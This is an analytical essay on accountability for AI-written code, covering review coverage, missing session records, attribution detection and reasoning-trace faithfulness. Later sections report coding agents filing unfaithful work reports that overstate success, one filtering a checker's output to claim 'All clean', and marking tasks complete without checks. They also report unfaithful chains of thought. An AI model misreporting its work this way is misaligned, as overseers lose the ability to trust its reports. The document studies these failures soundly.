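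The gap grows with AI's share of the code only if people can account for AI-written changes less often than for human-written ones. This is likely for recent code but much less clear for ten-year-old code.

### New code and the whole codebase

The companies' percentages mostly describe new code, but customers depend on all the code that is running, including code written long before coding agents existed. Suppose a codebase of constant size starts with no AI-written code, its developers replace a random 5% of it each month, and AI writes 80% of the replacements. After a year, about 54% (0.95^12) of the original code is left. AI has written 80% of the other 46%, or about 37% of the codebase. AI's share reaches 57% after two years and slowly approaches 80%. If developers replaced 1% of the code each month instead, AI's share would be only 9% after the first year.

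With the same r and q as before, about 17% of this codebase would be unexplained after a year, compared with 36% of the new changes. The 36% figure matters when last week's release broke the payment page, because the engineers will be looking at new changes. For a fault that has been there for years, the figure for the whole codebase is more relevant, and the engineers may be reading code by people who have left.

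Developers don't replace code at random, though. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose codebase grew from about 4 million to 6.5 million lines between 2024 and 2026, so at least 38% of the lines at the end were new. When developers started using AI, they produced about 44% more pull requests in repositories created since 2022, but only 12% more in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. The paper also cites research in which code written by agents changed more after it was merged than other code did. If much of the rewriting falls on recent AI-written code, old human-written code survives longer than the 5% calculation implies, and AI's share of the codebase rises more slowly.

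### Whether people understand less as volume rises

The table uses a q of 0.5 for every level of AI's share. If people understand less of the code when there is more of it, q falls and the gap widens faster than the table shows. With q at 0.3, the unexplained share at 80% AI-written changes is 50%.

The study by He and colleagues is a good test because it follows one company through the whole transition. In June 2025 the chief technology officer told the developers to use AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company paid for unlimited use of the tools. He and colleagues had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and could date each developer's first use of AI from the tools' logs. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. After allowing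 for trends that affected everyone at the company, He and colleagues estimate that AI accounted for only part of this increase and had multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5. By the end of the study period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

Human review did not keep up with the number of pull requests, which rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers rose to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had roughly twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also commented less often, leaving written comments on 21% of pull requests, down from about 39%. The share they approved without comment stayed at about half.

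If the 89% also held in early 2025, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The number on which a person commented rose by about two-thirds, so people at the company were reviewing more than before, but the amount of code grew faster.

Review coverage only roughly approximates q, because the developer who ran the session may understand the code without any review, and a reviewer can approve code without understanding it, as Ruth's colleague did. It still gives a sense of the range. The following estimates assume that AI's share is 90% and, as before, that a tenth of AI-written changes have session records. If every human review produced someone who could explain the change, 26% of changes would be unexplained, compared with 64% if only reviews with written comments did. The result depends more on whether reviewers who approve without comment understand the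 change than on the difference between Google's 75% and Anthropic's 80%.

Human code review has thinned similarly in open-source projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) analysed merged pull requests in more than 2,000 repositories belonging to AI developers and to larger organisations with AI projects. It compared early 2024, when it could detect no AI-written pull requests, with three quarters up to June 2026. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the earlier rate for pull requests with signs of AI use, and to 46% for the rest. The median regular contributor was submitting 2.8 times as much code. If reviewers had written the same number of comments on 2.8 times as much code, the rate would have fallen to about 35%, so the growth in code could explain the decline without any drop in reviewers'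 effort.

The same data contain evidence against a decline in review coverage. Throughout the period, people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without detected AI use. The rate for those with detected AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this difference disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues gave each contributor equal weight, so it was due to who was submitting the code. The exception was a group of 42 accounts that used automation to merge hundreds of pull requests in a quarter. The share of their work that people reviewed fell from about 50% to below 30%, or to about 40% when the comparison covered only repositories active throughout.

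Pull requests written by agents can get little human attention. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 of them in popular GitHub repositories. About 61% had no recorded review, and only 16% showed any human participation. Some of that participation was instructions to the agent rather than judgements on its code. These figures somewhat overstate the neglect, because a maintainer can read a pull request without leaving a record and the sample isn't limited to code that reached production.

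*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of the pull requests people wrote with AI came from contributors with no ownership of the code they were changing. Close review might have been most useful for changes from people with little ownership, but projects approved their AI-assisted pull requests faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members. The reverse was true of pull requests that people wrote alone. A newcomer used to have to show the maintainers that they understood a project. With AI, it seems they can often get a change merged without doing so, and then neither the author nor anyone on the project may be able to explain it.

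### Reviews that ask for reasons

However, some evidence suggests that reviewers who engage with AI-written code do not simply approve it. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-written code than on human-written code. A study by He and colleagues found that AI-authored pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than others by the same developer in the same month, after adjusting for size, and were no less likely to get a human review. But only 2.3% of the conversations Zhong and colleagues studied began with a person reviewing an agent's code. They also studied only code that somebody had commented on, so their result is compatible with most AI-written code getting no discussion.

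For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people with experience of code review in 31 countries. Respondents did not reject AI-written pull requests on principle, but they were more inclined to postpone or reject one that lacked a rationale tied to the project, evidence of testing, or a person who would own the code after the merge. If reviewers acted on this consistently, q would not fall much, since nobody could merge Ruth's loop without saying why it was safe to send a charge twice. But these are self-reports, and at the company that He and colleagues studied, the most common human review was an approval without comment.

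Even if automated reviewers catch defects, they are a poor replacement for human reviewers in spreading understanding of the code. In the conversations that Zhong and colleagues analysed, over 95% of AI agents' comments concerned defects or improvements to the code. People also asked why a change was made and passed on knowledge about the project, which is how a second person comes to understand the code. Between 85% and 87% of the reviews that an agent started ended after its first comment. When an agent reviewed agent-written code, that code was nearly always its own. A company that moves review from people to AI may therefore find as many bugs as before while fewer of its people can explain the code.

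### Flat revert rates

Code quality did not visibly decline at the company that doubled its output, though one might expect it to if understanding of the code had fallen sharply. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, usually because it broke something, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests after the rise of AI than before. In the one to two weeks after merging an AI-authored pull request, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to open a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They add that such measures miss production incidents, defects that surface late and the difficulty of maintaining code, and that the company may have labelled safer changes as AI-authored.

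Ruth's loop would have looked fine on both measures, because the first complaint came only after ten weeks. Flat revert rates are good evidence that most AI-written code works, and people ask for explanations less often when code works. But the rates are little evidence of whether anyone could explain the code if asked.

Experiments that measure understanding more directly have mixed results. In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, which Bodkin and colleagues cite, developers who learned a new programming library with AI's help understood its concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. A study cited by He and colleagues found weaker code ownership and understanding among developers using AI. They also cite a controlled experiment in which later developers had no more trouble extending code that others had written with AI than code written without it. These results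 can be reconciled, because a newcomer can learn to extend clear code by reading it, whoever wrote it, even when the person who merged it never understood it well. That would limit the harm from the first developer's weak understanding, except where the reason for the code can't be learned from the code itself.

None of this gives a value for q, so a company that wants to know its own would have to ask its developers. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick a piece of work and question the people responsible, who must answer without AI's help. They designed these audits for AI developers and have not yet tried them, but the sampling works for any software company. If nobody can explain a quarter of the work, 17 audits of randomly chosen pieces have a 99% chance of finding at least one that nobody can explain. If q were 0.5, four audits of AI-written changes without a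 session record would have a 94% chance of finding at least one that nobody could explain.

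## Why a missing session record goes unnoticed

Before auditors can question people about AI-written changes that have no session record, they need a list of those changes. An ordinary repository can't supply one because Git has no standard field for the session behind a commit. Unless someone adds a link to the session, the commit looks the same whether the transcript expired, the tool never saved one, or a person wrote the code by hand.

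Bookkeepers number invoices so that if a file goes from 1,046 to 1,048, anyone can see that 1,047 is missing. Git makes missing commits detectable in a similar way. Each commit contains the identifier of the one before it, so removing a commit from the middle of the history changes every later identifier. Sessions are not part of this chain, so deleting a transcript changes none of these identifiers.

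Software teams have no display that shows when a session record is missing, and the program builds and passes its tests without one. Other omissions are easier to notice. A pull request page shows whether anyone approved the change, which is how He and colleagues could measure the decline of human review at the company they studied. Testing tools list the lines that no test has run. Someone at Ruth's company discovered a missing session record only by looking for the reason behind the retry loop, ten weeks late, and the search revealed only that one loss.

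### Recorded, known missing and unknown

A commit counts as recorded if it links to a session record that still exists. It counts as known missing if there is evidence that an agent worked on it but nobody can produce the record, and as unknown if nothing shows whether an agent worked on it. Code that a person verifiably typed without an agent is not counted, because there was no session to record. The status of Ruth's commit is unknown to the engineer who finds it, because it has her name and a five-word message, as it might if she had written the code herself.

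Suppose a company merges 1,000 commits in a month. Of these, 100 link to a kept transcript, 300 name an agent but have no transcript, and 600 have neither. At least 300 records are missing, and as many as 900 are missing if agents wrote every commit. The share of AI-written commits that have a record, called *r* in the model of the gap, is therefore between 10% and 25%. The company knows it has 100 records, but it can't calculate *r* exactly because it doesn't know how many of the 600 unmarked commits agents wrote.

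Counting the 600 as human could misclassify some of them. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute over an open-source media player, whose maintainer closed a pull request as probably AI-generated. The change touched 95 files and added 8,770 lines, and none of its commits had an agent's signature. The contributor replied that AI had only helped with autocompletion. More than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment, but that doesn't establish who was right. A dataset that treats unsigned commits as human would label this change human-written without any evidence that the contributor's account was true.

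### How often anyone discloses an agent's work

The unknown group is large in public repositories. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched more than 180 million repositories for four kinds of trace: commits from an agent's own account, characteristic text in commit messages, tool names added to a developer's author name, and configuration files for a coding tool. The paper classes an agent as "silent" if it leaves traces in fewer than 0.5% of commits. In December 2024, GitHub Copilot was silent by this definition, although 92,276 projects contained its configuration file. Cursor, another coding tool, had files in 28,909 projects, but the search could not attribute any commits to it.

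A configuration file shows only that someone set up a project for an AI tool. By April 2026, 21,078 projects had configuration files for Claude, and 63.6% of them also had at least one commit with Claude's signature. In the remaining 7,700 or so, Claude may have written much of the code or none of it.

An AI agent's commits are easy to undercount even when it usually labels them. Claude Code normally adds a trailer, a line in a fixed format at the end of the commit message, that names Claude as co-author. In their October 2025 data, Khosravani and Mockus found 28,154 commits under Claude's own account. Searching the commit messages as well raised the total to 850,157, so the account search alone had found 3.3% of them. They treat the larger number as a lower bound, though it includes some false matches. In a hand-checked sample of 80 message matches from the same data, covering several agents,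 75% were correct.

Disclosure is also rare in projects that ask for it. In *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software*, Li, Chase and colleagues (2026) examined 11 quantum computing projects and 8 other scientific Python projects from January to September 2026. They scanned the attribution lines of commits and the text of pull requests, after removing template text that asked about AI.

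| | Quantum projects | Other scientific projects |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of pull requests that disclose AI use | 0.43% | 4.56% |
| Median share of commits that disclose AI use | 0.57% | 1.54% |
| Projects whose pull request template asks for disclosure | 3 of 11 | 8 of 8 |

In a survey that Li and colleagues also analyse, 715 of 917 respondents said they used AI for quantum tasks. The respondents were not necessarily contributors to these projects, and the tasks included reading papers. Still, with AI use so widespread, disclosure on fewer than one pull request in 200 probably understates it, and Li and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds. The rates can also depend on one person's habits. In one project, a single maintainer wrote 1,107 of the 1,145 commits that disclosed AI use.

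A setting that the developer has never looked at can determine whether a commit names the agent. Horikawa and colleagues note that Claude Code lets users replace its attribution with any text, that Cursor lets users and administrators turn off its attribution trailer, and that the default for crediting Copilot in VS Code changed in three consecutive releases. A rise or fall in disclosure may therefore reflect a software update rather than a change in how people work.

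Some projects tell coding agents to leave their names out of commit messages and pull requests. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) examined coding-agent instruction files, AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, from 22,854 popular and active GitHub repositories. About a quarter of the repositories had at least one. Among the files with rules on commit messages, 7.4% forbade crediting the AI and 3.5% required it. Rules on pull request descriptions more often required disclosure (5.7% of the files) than forbade it (1.9%). A language model classified the statements, and Zarzycki did not correct the percentages for its errors, so figures this small are rough.

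Rules that ban AI credits in commit messages and rules that ask for AI disclosure in pull requests were mostly in different repositories, though a project could sensibly have both. Where only the ban applies, an agent that obeys it produces a commit that doesn't show whether AI was involved.

An earlier study, *The AI Attribution Paradox* (Kraishan, 2025), argues that low disclosure is strategic, because developers weigh the expectation of openness against the scrutiny that an admission attracts. The study found explicit attribution in 29.5% of 14,300 commits from 7,393 repositories. These commits received 23% more questions and 21% more comments, though the general tone stayed neutral. The share with explicit attribution rose from near zero in early 2024 to 40% by late 2025.

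The sample can't show how many developers disclose AI use, because Kraishan found the commits by searching for the names of AI tools, which excluded commits that didn't mention AI. His figure of 29.5% therefore describes only how people phrase a mention of AI, and the share among all AI-assisted commits must be lower. His data also suggest an alternative to the strategic explanation. Explicit attribution appeared in 80.5% of the commits that involved Claude and 9.0% of those that involved Copilot. A trailer that one tool adds automatically would explain much of that difference, whereas developers' fear of scrutiny could explain it only if that fear varied enormously by tool.

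### Guessing authorship from the commit

If agents write differently from people, software might be able to recognise their work later, leaving fewer changes of unknown origin. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) tested this on 33,580 pull requests from five agents and 6,618 that a research dataset labelled as human. The study first removed explicit signs of AI, such as co-author lines, links to the tools, vendors' templates and tool names. It then trained a model on the remaining text of the descriptions, commit messages and code, and on measurements such as the number of files changed.

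On equal numbers of AI and human pull requests, the model reached an F1 score of 0.89. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are correct with the share of real cases found. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing on a balanced set scores about 0.5. With the title and description alone, the model scored 0.85, and it still scored 0.81 in a stricter test that used different repositories for training and testing, each containing both kinds of pull request. With the code alone, it scored only 0.65, so the model recognised agents mainly by how they describe a change.

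Ghaleb also found explicit signs of AI in 334 (5.0%) of the 6,618 pull requests that the dataset had labelled as human based on the submitting account. The model's inputs excluded these signs, yet they appeared in 39% of the "human" pull requests that it rated at least 90% likely to be AI-written, so its ratings evidently reflect real AI use. But a developer could weaken the signal by telling the agent to write plainly, for example in a CLAUDE.md file.

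Single commits are harder to classify, and real repositories do not contain equal numbers of agent and human commits. Horikawa and colleagues collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories, masked the agents' signatures and tried several detectors. Given a random agent commit and a random human one, the best detector on the full test set would rank the agent's as more suspicious 86% of the time. But signed agent commits made up only 5.9% of commits in these repositories. At that share, 33% of the commits the detector flagged were by agents, and it found half of all the agents' commits. OpenAI's gpt-6-sol, a general-purpose model, did no better than the purpose-built detectors on a smaller sample.

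The same detector would give different results at a company where AI writes most of the code. If agents wrote 800 of the 1,000 commits and the error rates stayed the same, about 97% of the flags would be correct. However, the detector would still miss around 400 agent commits, which would be two-thirds of the commits it left unflagged. The company could trust a flag, but it couldn't treat a missing flag as evidence that a person wrote the code.

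The error rates may not hold, because the detectors relied heavily on message length. In a typical repository, the median Claude Code message had 73 words and the median human one had 10. When Horikawa and colleagues compared commits of similar size from the same repository and month, the same method ranked Claude Code's commits correctly only 60% of the time, where chance would be 50%. It did so 52% of the time when the training data contained no Claude Code commits. Accuracy for Copilot fell and recovered within about a year, apparently because Copilot's message templates changed. The detectors would probably classify Ruth's commit, which has a five-word message, as human-written.

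These tests have a weakness that a larger sample would not fix. They count a commit as "human" if it has no recognised sign of AI, so some of the apparent false alarms may be undeclared work by agents. The detectors also learned from commits that agents had signed, and unsigned work may come from different developers with different habits.

If a detector were always right, the company could move Ruth's commit from unknown to known missing, and an engineer would know not to rely on Ruth's memory for the details. The engineer still would not know why the loop relies on the order number, because the detector uses the commit message and the diff, which the engineer already has, and neither contains the reason. Horikawa and colleagues recommend using scores to decide which commits to review first, and recording attribution when the commit is made.

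### Cases that strain the three statuses

Some code comes from an AI system without any coding agent. A developer may describe a problem to a chatbot in a browser and paste forty lines of the reply into the editor. The reasons stay in the chat, perhaps under a personal account, while the repository shows an ordinary commit. There was no agent session, but calling the code hand-typed would be misleading, since the developer may understand it no better than Ruth understood the loop. The session record should be marked "unknown" until the developer declares the source, and "known missing" after that unless someone saves the chat.

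Many teams squash a pull request when they merge it, combining all its commits into one. This keeps the history short but can discard the individual messages and trailers. Khosravani and Mockus found 843 commits by OpenAI's Codex in their census, while a separate dataset contained 814,522 pull requests opened by Codex. They attribute the difference to squashed merges that erase the agent's name. Their search identified 37 of the 84,704 repositories with Codex pull requests.

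A squashed commit may combine work from two agent sessions with an hour of manual editing. If only one session has a record, labeling the whole commit as recorded hides the fact that the other session's record is missing. Before the merge, while the separate commits are still easy to see, a team has to list every session that contributed and note whether each has a record.

An agent can also hand parts of its task to sub-agents, which work separately and report back. Suppose Ruth's agent had sent a sub-agent to find out how the processor handles repeated requests, and got the answer "the reference field prevents duplicates". The main transcript might include that answer but not show whether the sub-agent had opened the documentation. The commit would still count as recorded because it links to an existing transcript, even though the decisive step was missing. To avoid this, a record has to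 identify every sub-agent session that contributed to it.

If Ruth's commit had included a session number, the engineer would have followed it, found nothing and known that a transcript had once existed. Without the number, the engineer could not tell whether the transcript had been deleted or had never existed. The number is therefore worth including even when the transcript will be gone in 30 days.

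Abandoned sessions fit the scheme worst because they have no commit to give a status to. Suppose Ruth spent Monday trying to build the queue with an agent, discarded the work, and then wrote the retry loop herself on Tuesday. The loop would correctly count as hand-written, but Monday's session would best explain its design. A check that starts from commits can't find that session, but one that starts from a list of sessions can.

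### What it would take to check Microsoft's statement

On 12 and 13 November 2026, an outage cut off users of Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft services around the world. In a 13 November statement reproduced in NDTV Profit's *'Recovery Is Underway'* (2026), Microsoft called the outage "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI / agents". Microsoft traced it to a problem that was introduced during an earlier network capacity upgrade and surfaced after a recent network change.

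According to Microsoft's preliminary incident report, as described in IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026), a defect entered the software of Microsoft's network gateway servers in July and went undetected. In November, a routine switchover in Teams sent more traffic through the gateway while about 14% of the server capacity was unavailable for an unrelated reason. As servers stopped responding, their traffic moved to the others and overloaded them too. At the worst point, more than 80% of the gateway servers were unresponsive. Microsoft repeated in the report that AI agents were not involved.

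Neither account gives a reason to think the statement is false. Long before coding agents existed, engineers knew that defects can stay hidden until traffic changes, and Microsoft's engineers can see far more than outsiders can. But people had reason to ask about AI, since it was already writing some of Microsoft's code the year before. The sentence about AI could mean several things, and an outsider would need different records to check each one.

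| Possible meaning | Records that would support it |
|---|---|
| No agent wrote the defective gateway code | The commits that introduced the defect, and a complete list of agent sessions that touched that code |
| No agent planned or carried out the capacity upgrade | The change request and the commands, with the person or program behind each |
| No agent started the switchover or redirected traffic | Control-system logs that distinguish AI agents from ordinary automation |
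| AI products did not cause the overload | Gateway traffic for each service before and during the outage |

The claim that no agent wrote the code is the hardest to check, because it is negative and concerns work done months earlier. One transcript can prove that an agent wrote a line, but to show that no agent did, an investigator has to search a complete list of sessions and find none that fits. If the list leaves out developers who use a chatbot in a browser, finding no match does not rule out that one of them got the code from the chatbot. The investigator can still do this check after the transcripts have expired, as long as the list survives.

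Outsiders also can't read Microsoft's private code, so in practice an independent auditor would have to examine the records and publish which tools and dates those records covered. Microsoft may well have everything listed in the table, but an outage notice isn't the place to publish it.

After a separate failure in American air traffic control that week, the head of the Federal Aviation Administration, Bryan Bedford, made a more cautious claim. He said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related", according to IBTimes UK, while investigators were still looking for the root cause. An investigator can truthfully say that about a commit without knowing whether AI wrote it, but needs evidence of how the code was written to say that AI was not involved.

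### Making the gaps countable

A company could detect missing session records by keeping a central list of every session that should have one. Whenever an agent session starts, the tool or the company's own software would add an entry with a session number, the user, the tool and the repository, plus the parent session if the new one belongs to a sub-agent. The entry needs no prompts or command output, so it is much less likely than a transcript to expose a password, and the company can keep it for years after the transcript is gone. If the numbers are consecutive, a deleted entry leaves a visible gap. Anthropic's existing list of enterprise sessions would need to include at least the repository to serve this purpose.

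The company then compares the list with the repository. For each commit, it looks for the sessions that contributed to it and checks whether their records still exist. For each session, it looks for a resulting commit. Some sessions have none because the attempt was abandoned, and a developer can note in a sentence whether it influenced later work. Khosravani and Mockus call for a standard way to mark AI's contribution in commits, which would make this matching far easier.

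Commits that match nothing should stay marked "unknown" until someone supplies evidence. If they default to "human", every forgotten label makes the company's records look more complete than they are. Horikawa and colleagues suggest that maintainers who need attribution require disclosure and check for it automatically. The check should accept "unknown", because a developer who has to choose between "human" and "AI" to get a merge through will sometimes guess. Declarations of manual work can be wrong too, and the list helps to test them. If a developer says she typed a change by hand but an agent session edited the same file ten minutes earlier, someone should ask her about it.

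Suppose the company with 1,000 commits does all this. It matches 450 of its 600 unexplained commits to agent sessions whose transcripts are gone, and establishes that people wrote another 100 without an agent.

| Status | From the repository alone | After matching |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 100 | 100 |
| Known missing | 300 | 750 |
| Unknown | 600 | 50 |
| No agent session | 0 | 100 |

The company now knows that between 750 and 800 records are missing, whereas before the number could have been anywhere from 300 to 900. Between 11% and 12% of AI-written commits have a record. The company has recovered no transcripts, and its known losses have risen from 300 to 750, so a manager who watches only the known losses will think the problem has grown. An auditor can now draw a sample from the 750 and ask the people responsible to explain the code. Most commits from before the list began will remain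 unknown, and in an old codebase they may be the majority.

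## Whether a session record explains the code

Suppose Ruth's company had kept everything from her session, including the agent's reasoning trace in readable form. The engineer investigating the double charge could then search the record for the reason the loop relies on the order number. How much the engineer should trust the answer depends on which part of the record it comes from.

A full session record includes the files the agent read, the edits it made and the commands it ran, together with their results. It also includes the agent's reasoning trace and its statements to the user about its work.

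| Layer | Example from Ruth's session | What it can prove | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | The agent read four files, and one test failed before the final run passed | What the agent did, in what order and with what result | Why the agent did it, or whether the tests were good ones |
| Claims | The agent told Ruth that the service had no queue | What Ruth had heard when she accepted the work | That the claim is true |
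| Reasoning trace | One line assumes that the processor treats "reference" as an idempotency key | That the model produced this text before it wrote the loop | That this text is the reason for the loop |

### What the logged actions prove

The model decides which command to run, but the coding tool records the command and the computer's response in an action log. The log is therefore good evidence of what the agent did, even when the agent's own statements are unreliable. However, someone could later alter the log without being noticed unless it is tamper-evident.

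A complete log can also prove that something did not happen. Ruth's agent read four files and never opened the processor's documentation. The model may have learned about the processor in training, but it didn't check that knowledge during the session. The head of payments can establish this from the logged actions alone, without the reasoning trace.

The log has to include results as well as requests, because a request to edit a file can fail. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026), a study of one developer's sessions, reports 3,548 requests to change a file, of which 40 (1.1%) failed or never finished. A log of requests alone would make those 40 edits look as if they had been made.

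A passing test in the log is weak evidence that the code works. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend a program in stages, compares the agents' own tests with hidden ones. When the last test an agent ran had passed, its code also passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour in only 52.7% of stages. The rate was 24.5% after a stage the agent had got wrong. Among agents on the same stage of the same task, those whose last test passed also passed the hidden tests 52.9% of the time, compared with 47.9% for those whose last test failed. Ruth's log has the same weakness, because its passing test used a simulated payment processor that never charges twice.

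### What the agent's claims are worth

An agent usually ends its work with a report, which may be all the developer reads before accepting the code. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 such reports with their session transcripts, drawn from SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions in public repositories. In 162 of the reports (37%), at least one claim contradicted the transcript or went beyond what it supported, and 100 reports had two or more such claims.

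The false claims often accompanied real work. Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them, and 69% of these overstated what the work had achieved. One agent pushed a fix and reported that it was already in a pull request, but that pull request had merged more than an hour before the fix existed. Another filtered a code checker's output to show only the number of files checked and reported "All clean", but a later check found a formatting error. The developers in SWE-chat had chosen to log and publish their sessions, so the rates may differ for companies' private code.

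Agents' reports of failure seem more reliable than their reports of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where agents had to build or improve other agents, nine final reports lacked support in the record, and all nine described the work as complete. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure. In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output, though the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

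Keeping a transcript makes it possible to find such errors. Yang and colleagues built a detector that found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. But of 395 claims that users had challenged and agents had conceded, 56 (14%) remained unresolved because the records did not establish the state of the work at the time.

An accurate report can also leave out what matters. Ruth's agent never mentioned duplicate charges, so checking every sentence it wrote to her would not have exposed the assumption.

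### How often agents checked their work in 45 sessions

Khan and K S studied how often an agent hands back code without checking it. They used every transcript from the agent mode of GitHub Copilot on the first author's computer, 45 sessions from April to October 2026. The sessions were real work, much of it on tools for testing computer chips. They divided the sessions into 2,336 episodes, each running from one human prompt to the next. The agent edited code in 893 of these.

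An episode counted as unverified if the agent ran no check after its last code edit. A check could be running a test, compiling the code, running the changed program or opening the page in a browser. The episodes were labelled using rules, which the first author audited by inspecting random samples of 30. The first version of the rules labelled 42.1% of the code-editing episodes unverified, but only 20 of the 30 sampled labels were right, partly because the rules had missed informal checks. After three revisions, the rules labelled 25.1% unverified, and the samples showed that 25 of 30 "unverified" labels and 29 of 30 "verified" labels were right.

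Khan and K S then corrected for the remaining errors. They kept the 83.3% of "unverified" labels that the audit supported and added the 3.3% of "verified" labels that it did not:

0.251 × 0.833 + 0.749 × 0.033 = 23.4%

In roughly a quarter of the episodes, the agent returned control to the developer with its last edit unchecked. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 17.1% to 35.7%, because the audits were small.

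The agent's own to-do lists looked worse. It marked 322 items complete after editing files for them, and for 186 of these (57.8%) it had run no check since the last edit. Khan and K S did not correct this figure for the classifier's errors. The figure also includes any items the agent marked complete before testing them, so some of the 186 may have been checked later.

The study covers one developer, one coding product and one line of work, and the same person supplied the sessions, helped design the tool and carried out the audits. Some of its errors make the agents look worse than they were, because the transcripts don't show any testing the developer did by hand elsewhere. Others make them look better, because the rules record only whether a check ran, not whether it passed. Khan and K S call the work a pilot. They cite a benchmark study, AgentLens, that found missing checks, blind retries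 or similar flaws in 10.7% of successful runs, so the problem is probably not limited to this developer.

The definition of "verified" is also easy to meet. Ruth's agent ran all the tests after its last edit, so her session would have counted as verified. Even so, the study found checks that a repository would not record. Only 4.5% of the agent's checks were formal tests, while 40.3% were runs of the changed program. A one-off run usually leaves nothing in the commit, so without the transcript nobody could tell which episodes had been checked.

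### Whether the reasoning trace gives the real reasons

Researchers usually call a reasoning trace a chain of thought. Under Jacovi and Goldberg's (2020) definition, it is faithful if it accurately represents the process behind the model's output. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) identifies two common failures, stating reasons that played no part and omitting reasons that did. A faithful trace can still contain false beliefs. Ruth's agent was wrong about the "reference" field, but its trace was faithful if that belief is why it wrote the loop as it did.

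*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) makes the definition testable. Reasoning is faithful if the prompt influences the answer through the written reasoning, and unfaithful if the prompt influences the answer directly, in which case the written reasoning may be sensible but have no effect on the answer. One test is to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. If someone removed the line about the "reference" field and the model still wrote the same loop, the line was probably not the reason for the loop.

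To test whether a model's reasoning trace is faithful, researchers often ask the model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to one of the answers. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful trace should mention it. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports the same kind of experiment on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these cases in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across the models.

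These rates depend heavily on the type of hint and the method of judging, so an engineer can't use any single percentage to decide how far to trust a given trace. For one kind of hint, the models' overall rate was 35.5%. Young notes that three methods of judging the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. In another study he describes, DeepSeek-R1 reported harmful hints in logic puzzles 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

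A coding session also differs from a multiple-choice question. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises research in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to do the task, and other research in which models kept producing reasoning long after they had settled on an answer. A model probably needs written reasoning more to follow a payment through four files than to pick a letter from A to D, but it hardly needs any to choose a delay of a second or two. The engineer should therefore be more sceptical of any reason the trace gives for that delay than of the reasoning on how the four files fit together.

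### Mistaken beliefs in coding agents' traces

*From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence on code. It studied 400 runs, in which four models with readable reasoning traces each attempted 100 programming tasks. An AI system extracted every checkable statement about the task or the existing code, about 191 per run, and compared each with the evidence. At least 9.6% were false. Most of the false statements named the right function or file but misdescribed what it did, as Ruth's agent did with the "reference" field.

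Of the 188 failed runs, 127 had at least one false statement that Wang and colleagues could link to a defect in the code. In one task, an agent had to reserve certain tags for privileged users of a forum. Its trace includes the question of whether capital letters should matter and the answer "Probably exact". The forum converted all tags to lower case before storing them, so an ordinary user could get a reserved tag by typing it in capitals. Those two words would give an investigator a record of the reasoning behind the flaw, which was missing in Ruth's case.

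The other 61 failed runs had no such statement. Some of the defects in those runs arose only during editing. For example, one agent planned to move a function to a new file, but deleted it from the old file and never added it to the new one. If the agent didn't notice the omission, the trace can't contain a reason for it.

To test the links, Wang and colleagues returned to the point just before the agent submitted its code, corrected one false statement and asked for a revision. The agent fixed the linked defect in 162 of 182 cases (89%). They conclude that the false statements caused the defects, which may be right, but pointing out the mistake could have prompted the same repair even if the original statement had played no part. The test does show that the statement and the defect concern the same mistake, which is enough to help an engineer find it.

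False statements were almost as common in successful runs, 97% of which had at least one. In the failed runs, only about one false statement in 26 was directly linked to a defect. An engineer who already knows that customers are paying twice can search the trace for anything about duplicates, but someone reading it before the release would have to pick the dangerous assumption out of many harmless mistakes.

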